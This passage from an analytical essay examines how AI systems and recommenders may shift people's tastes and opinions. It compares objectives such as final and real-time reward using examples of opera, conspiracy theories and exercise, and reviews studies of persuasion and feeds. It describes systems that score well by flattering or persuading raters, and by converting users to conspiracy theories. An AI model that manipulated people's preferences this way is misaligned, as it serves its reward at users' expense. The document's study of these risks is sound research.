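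Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose tastes are used to score each step. The table applies them to the opera plan, assuming that the ticket costs 8 whichever tastes are used, that doing nothing scores 0, and that without the assistant the woman would have come to value the ticket at 3.

| Objective | Tastes that judge the plan | Value minus cost | Decision |
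|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Those she has now | 0 − 8 = −8 | Refuse |
| Final reward | Those she ends up with | 10 − 8 = 2 | Go ahead |
| Real-time reward | Those she has at each moment | 10 − 8 = 2 | Go ahead |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the assistant | 3 − 8 = −5 | Refuse |
| Constrained real-time | Those she has at each moment, but the assistant may not alter them | 3 − 8 = −5 | Refuse |
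| Myopic | Those she has now, looking only one step ahead | −8 | Refuse |
| Privileged | Those of one chosen version of her, such as an ideal self | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| Unambiguous desirability | Those of every state she could reach, all of which must find the plan at least as good as doing nothing | −8 by her present tastes | Refuse |

An assistant that corrects her forecast and then acts on the result has in effect adopted the final or the real-time objective.

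### How each objective fails

The final objective permits any influence that leaves the person pleased. Even a single step justifies converting Bob, because the converted Bob would rate that step 100, while an unconverted Bob would rate being left alone only 10. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this objective. People rate a response after reading it, so a model can score well by flattering or persuading them.

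Scoring each moment by the tastes of that moment seems fairer, because the person living through it is the judge. Bob then gives −100 to the first conspiracy theory and 100 to each one after that. Over two steps, converting him scores 0 and leaving him alone scores 20. Over three, converting him scores 100 and leaving him alone scores 30. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with one possible, irreversible change of tastes. If the system can keep the changed person more satisfied on average than the unchanged one, making the change always scores higher over a long enough horizon. They think recommender systems trained to maximise long-run engagement come close to this objective.

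It also rewards the assistant for changing the woman's tastes sooner. Suppose the opera season has ten evenings, each worth 1 to her once she likes opera. If her taste changes only after the fourth evening, she enjoys six of them, and the plan scores 6 − 8 = −2. If the assistant changes her taste before the season starts, she enjoys all ten, and the plan scores 10 − 8 = 2.

If the assistant serves her present tastes, changing her would not change the standard by which it judges its actions. That looks safer, but a system that had learned Bob's tastes after his conversion would keep feeding him conspiracy theories and draw him back if he lost interest. Serving people's present tastes can also push them away from those tastes. In an example adapted from Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. An assistant that serves his present ambition gets him writing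 and keeps him at it after he comes to detest it.

The natural-shifts objective allows for growth that would have happened anyway. If the woman would have come to value the ticket at 9 on her own, the plan passes with a score of 1. But the objective also allows for any other change that would have happened. If she would have drifted into gambling, her assistant would judge its plans by a gambler's tastes. Nor does the objective help Derek. He would have kept his ambition without the assistant, so the objective still favours making him a poet.

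Forbidding all influence prevents these outcomes but leaves the system little to do. Unambiguous desirability is slightly more permissive. A free opera ticket would pass, because it is worth 0 to her now and 10 later, but her present self would object to paying anything for it. The only option that passes for Bob is leaving him alone. This objective would also stop a tutor or a therapist whenever one version of the person preferred to be left alone.

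Making the system short-sighted helps in some cases and does harm in others. Clickbait pleases readers at first but makes them lose trust in the site, so a system that looks only one step ahead serves it, while one that looks further learns not to. But in Bob's case, looking further ahead makes conversion worthwhile for the system.

Carroll and colleagues list extrapolated volition as an example of a privileged objective. They see nothing wrong with it if designers choose the right version of the person, but that choice is difficult. Following extrapolated volition might also lead an assistant to turn someone into a person quite unlike their idealised self, as serving Derek's ambition would.

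A defender of the real-time objective could accept what it implies for Bob, since he gains more than he loses if the numbers are right. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes a life's value is the sum of the value of its moments, and that 100 means as much for the converted Bob as for the original. Pettigrew's weighted average has the same problem.

They also give an example that has exactly the same numbers as Bob's, but that most people would probably judge differently. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and doesn't want an AI trainer to nudge her into exercise. Once she is up and energised, she is glad of the nudges. Many people who would object to converting Bob would approve of getting Diana off the couch. No objective that depends only on states, actions and rewards can distinguish the two cases.

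Acceptable and unacceptable influence on a person's tastes must differ in how the change comes about, such as whether the system told the truth and whether the person could easily turn back. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) similarly distinguishes legitimate changes of preference, which an AI system should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore, and argues that designers have to understand the mechanism behind a change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that a system judged only by how well it satisfies expressed preferences could succeed by shaping what people want.

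### Evidence that AI systems change opinions

An opinion, unlike a taste, is a view about what is true or right. A new opinion can lead to a new taste, but a study that measures one gives little evidence of how much the other changes, if at all.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured changes in opinion. People in Britain rated a policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, AI moved ratings by about 13 points and elite competitive debaters moved them by 8.3. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent across the groups of human persuaders.

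The AI seems to have had an advantage because it supplied more information, faster. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Supplying information is closer to Yudkowsky's "knew more" than to changing a taste, if the information is true and not chosen to mislead. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children. But a donation is a single act, and the researchers measured opinions straight after the conversation, so these results show strong short-term persuasion rather than lasting change.

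In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the other direction.

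According to the University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, users kept following accounts they had found through the algorithm even after it was turned off. The experiment changed people's opinions on current issues but not their party identification, which may take much longer to change.

These results may help to explain why earlier studies found little effect from changing the feed. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers changed people's Facebook and Instagram feeds, for instance by showing them less from politically like-minded sources, but did not reduce polarised attitudes. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* points out that those studies could not show whether the algorithm had already shaped people's views before the experiments began.

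Lasting changes in behaviour can also be mistaken for changes in taste. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in which a temporary campaign on a platform raised engagement long after it ended. The recommender had learned from people's clicks during the campaign and changed what it showed them, and much of the evidence suggested that this was why engagement stayed higher. An analyst who saw only the later clicks might have concluded that people's tastes had changed.

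### Evidence that AI systems change tastes

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, come closer to measuring a taste. Working with OpenAI, they had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues, and whether they would choose to talk to a human about them.

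| Topic of daily chats | Would choose an AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Free choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Daily chatbot use alone was not enough to change people's answers, since the non-personal group's answers barely changed. The comparison is weakened because the groups already differed at the start by up to 11 points in their willingness to choose an AI. Uneven dropout may be one reason, since only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled remained in the analysis. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's initial answers and still found the effect. They relied on what people said at the end of the month and did not record whom people actually turned to or whether the shift lasted.

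Some of the shift may come from people correcting their forecasts of how much they would like talking to an AI, rather than coming to like it more. In two shorter experiments, Shi and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk with either an AI or a human stranger for five minutes about an emotional experience. Afterwards, 70.1 percent of those who had talked to an AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked to a stranger. People also rated the AI as more supportive than they had expected.

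Learning about AI is a weaker explanation for why fewer people in the month-long study would choose a human. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) gives more direct evidence of a change in taste. Over three weeks and 12 sessions, people who talked to an AI that flattered and agreed with them came to find dealing with other people harder and less rewarding. Their experience of human company changed, though three weeks is too short to show whether the change persists.

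### Limiting the influence

With a **no-influence baseline**, the assistant would compare its plans with what a person would have wanted without it. One difficulty is that people may not return to that state when the influence is removed, as they did not when the algorithm was switched off in the experiment on X. Designers also have to decide what counts as no influence. Carroll and colleagues note that studies of social media have used a chronological feed, random recommendations and no platform at all as baselines, and each could give a different answer.

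Tastes also change without AI influence. *HorizonBench* (2026), a test of how well assistants keep up with changing preferences, surveyed 160 people about 52 everyday preferences over 13 weeks. In its simulations, each life event has a 15 percent chance of changing some of a user's preferences, a figure based partly on that survey. A control group can separate an assistant's average effect from changes that would have happened anyway, but it can't show how the assistant changed any one person's tastes.

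**Consent** would let people decide which changes they want. Carroll and colleagues describe two versions. Paul and Cass Sunstein accept a nudge if the person judges herself better off afterwards. Pettigrew objects that the nudge may have manipulated that judgement, and asks for approval both before and after. He means approval by the weighted judgement of all a person's selves, so a woman who is bored by opera could approve of becoming someone who loves it, even at a price of 8.

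She can't give informed approval on the basis of a biased forecast, so the assistant should tell her that the ticket would be worth 10 to her. But knowing this makes her more likely to agree, so she also needs to consider whether she wants her tastes to change, not only whether she would enjoy the result. An assistant that can persuade nearly half of a policy's opponents to support it is also poorly suited to asking her, especially if its owner profits from selling opera tickets. Often nobody asks at all. People in Shi and colleagues' free-choice group moved towards AI almost as much as those assigned to personal topics, though nobody had proposed that change to them.

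A **limit on how far tastes may move** does not require the person's agreement. It could be a fixed cap or a penalty for each unit of change. A penalty of 0.2 per unit would reduce the opera plan's value to zero, since 10 − 8 − 0.2 × 10 = 0, and any higher penalty would stop the plan. The woman's own bias worked like a penalty of 0.4.

Like the bias, such a limit doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. It discourages a love of opera, a gambling habit and a recovery from depression at the same rate, unless designers set different rates and so decide which changes are good. An assistant could also get round a monthly cap by shifting her tastes one unit a month for ten months. Measuring every change from her original tastes would prevent that, but it would increasingly tie her to tastes she no longer had.

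Opera is cheap to try and easy to give up, so the assistant could offer her one free evening of it and let her decide what to do next. She would learn more from that evening than from any forecast. But it would also be the assistant's first step in changing her taste, and if she came home wanting more, she might not know whether the evening had revealed a taste she already had or created a new one.
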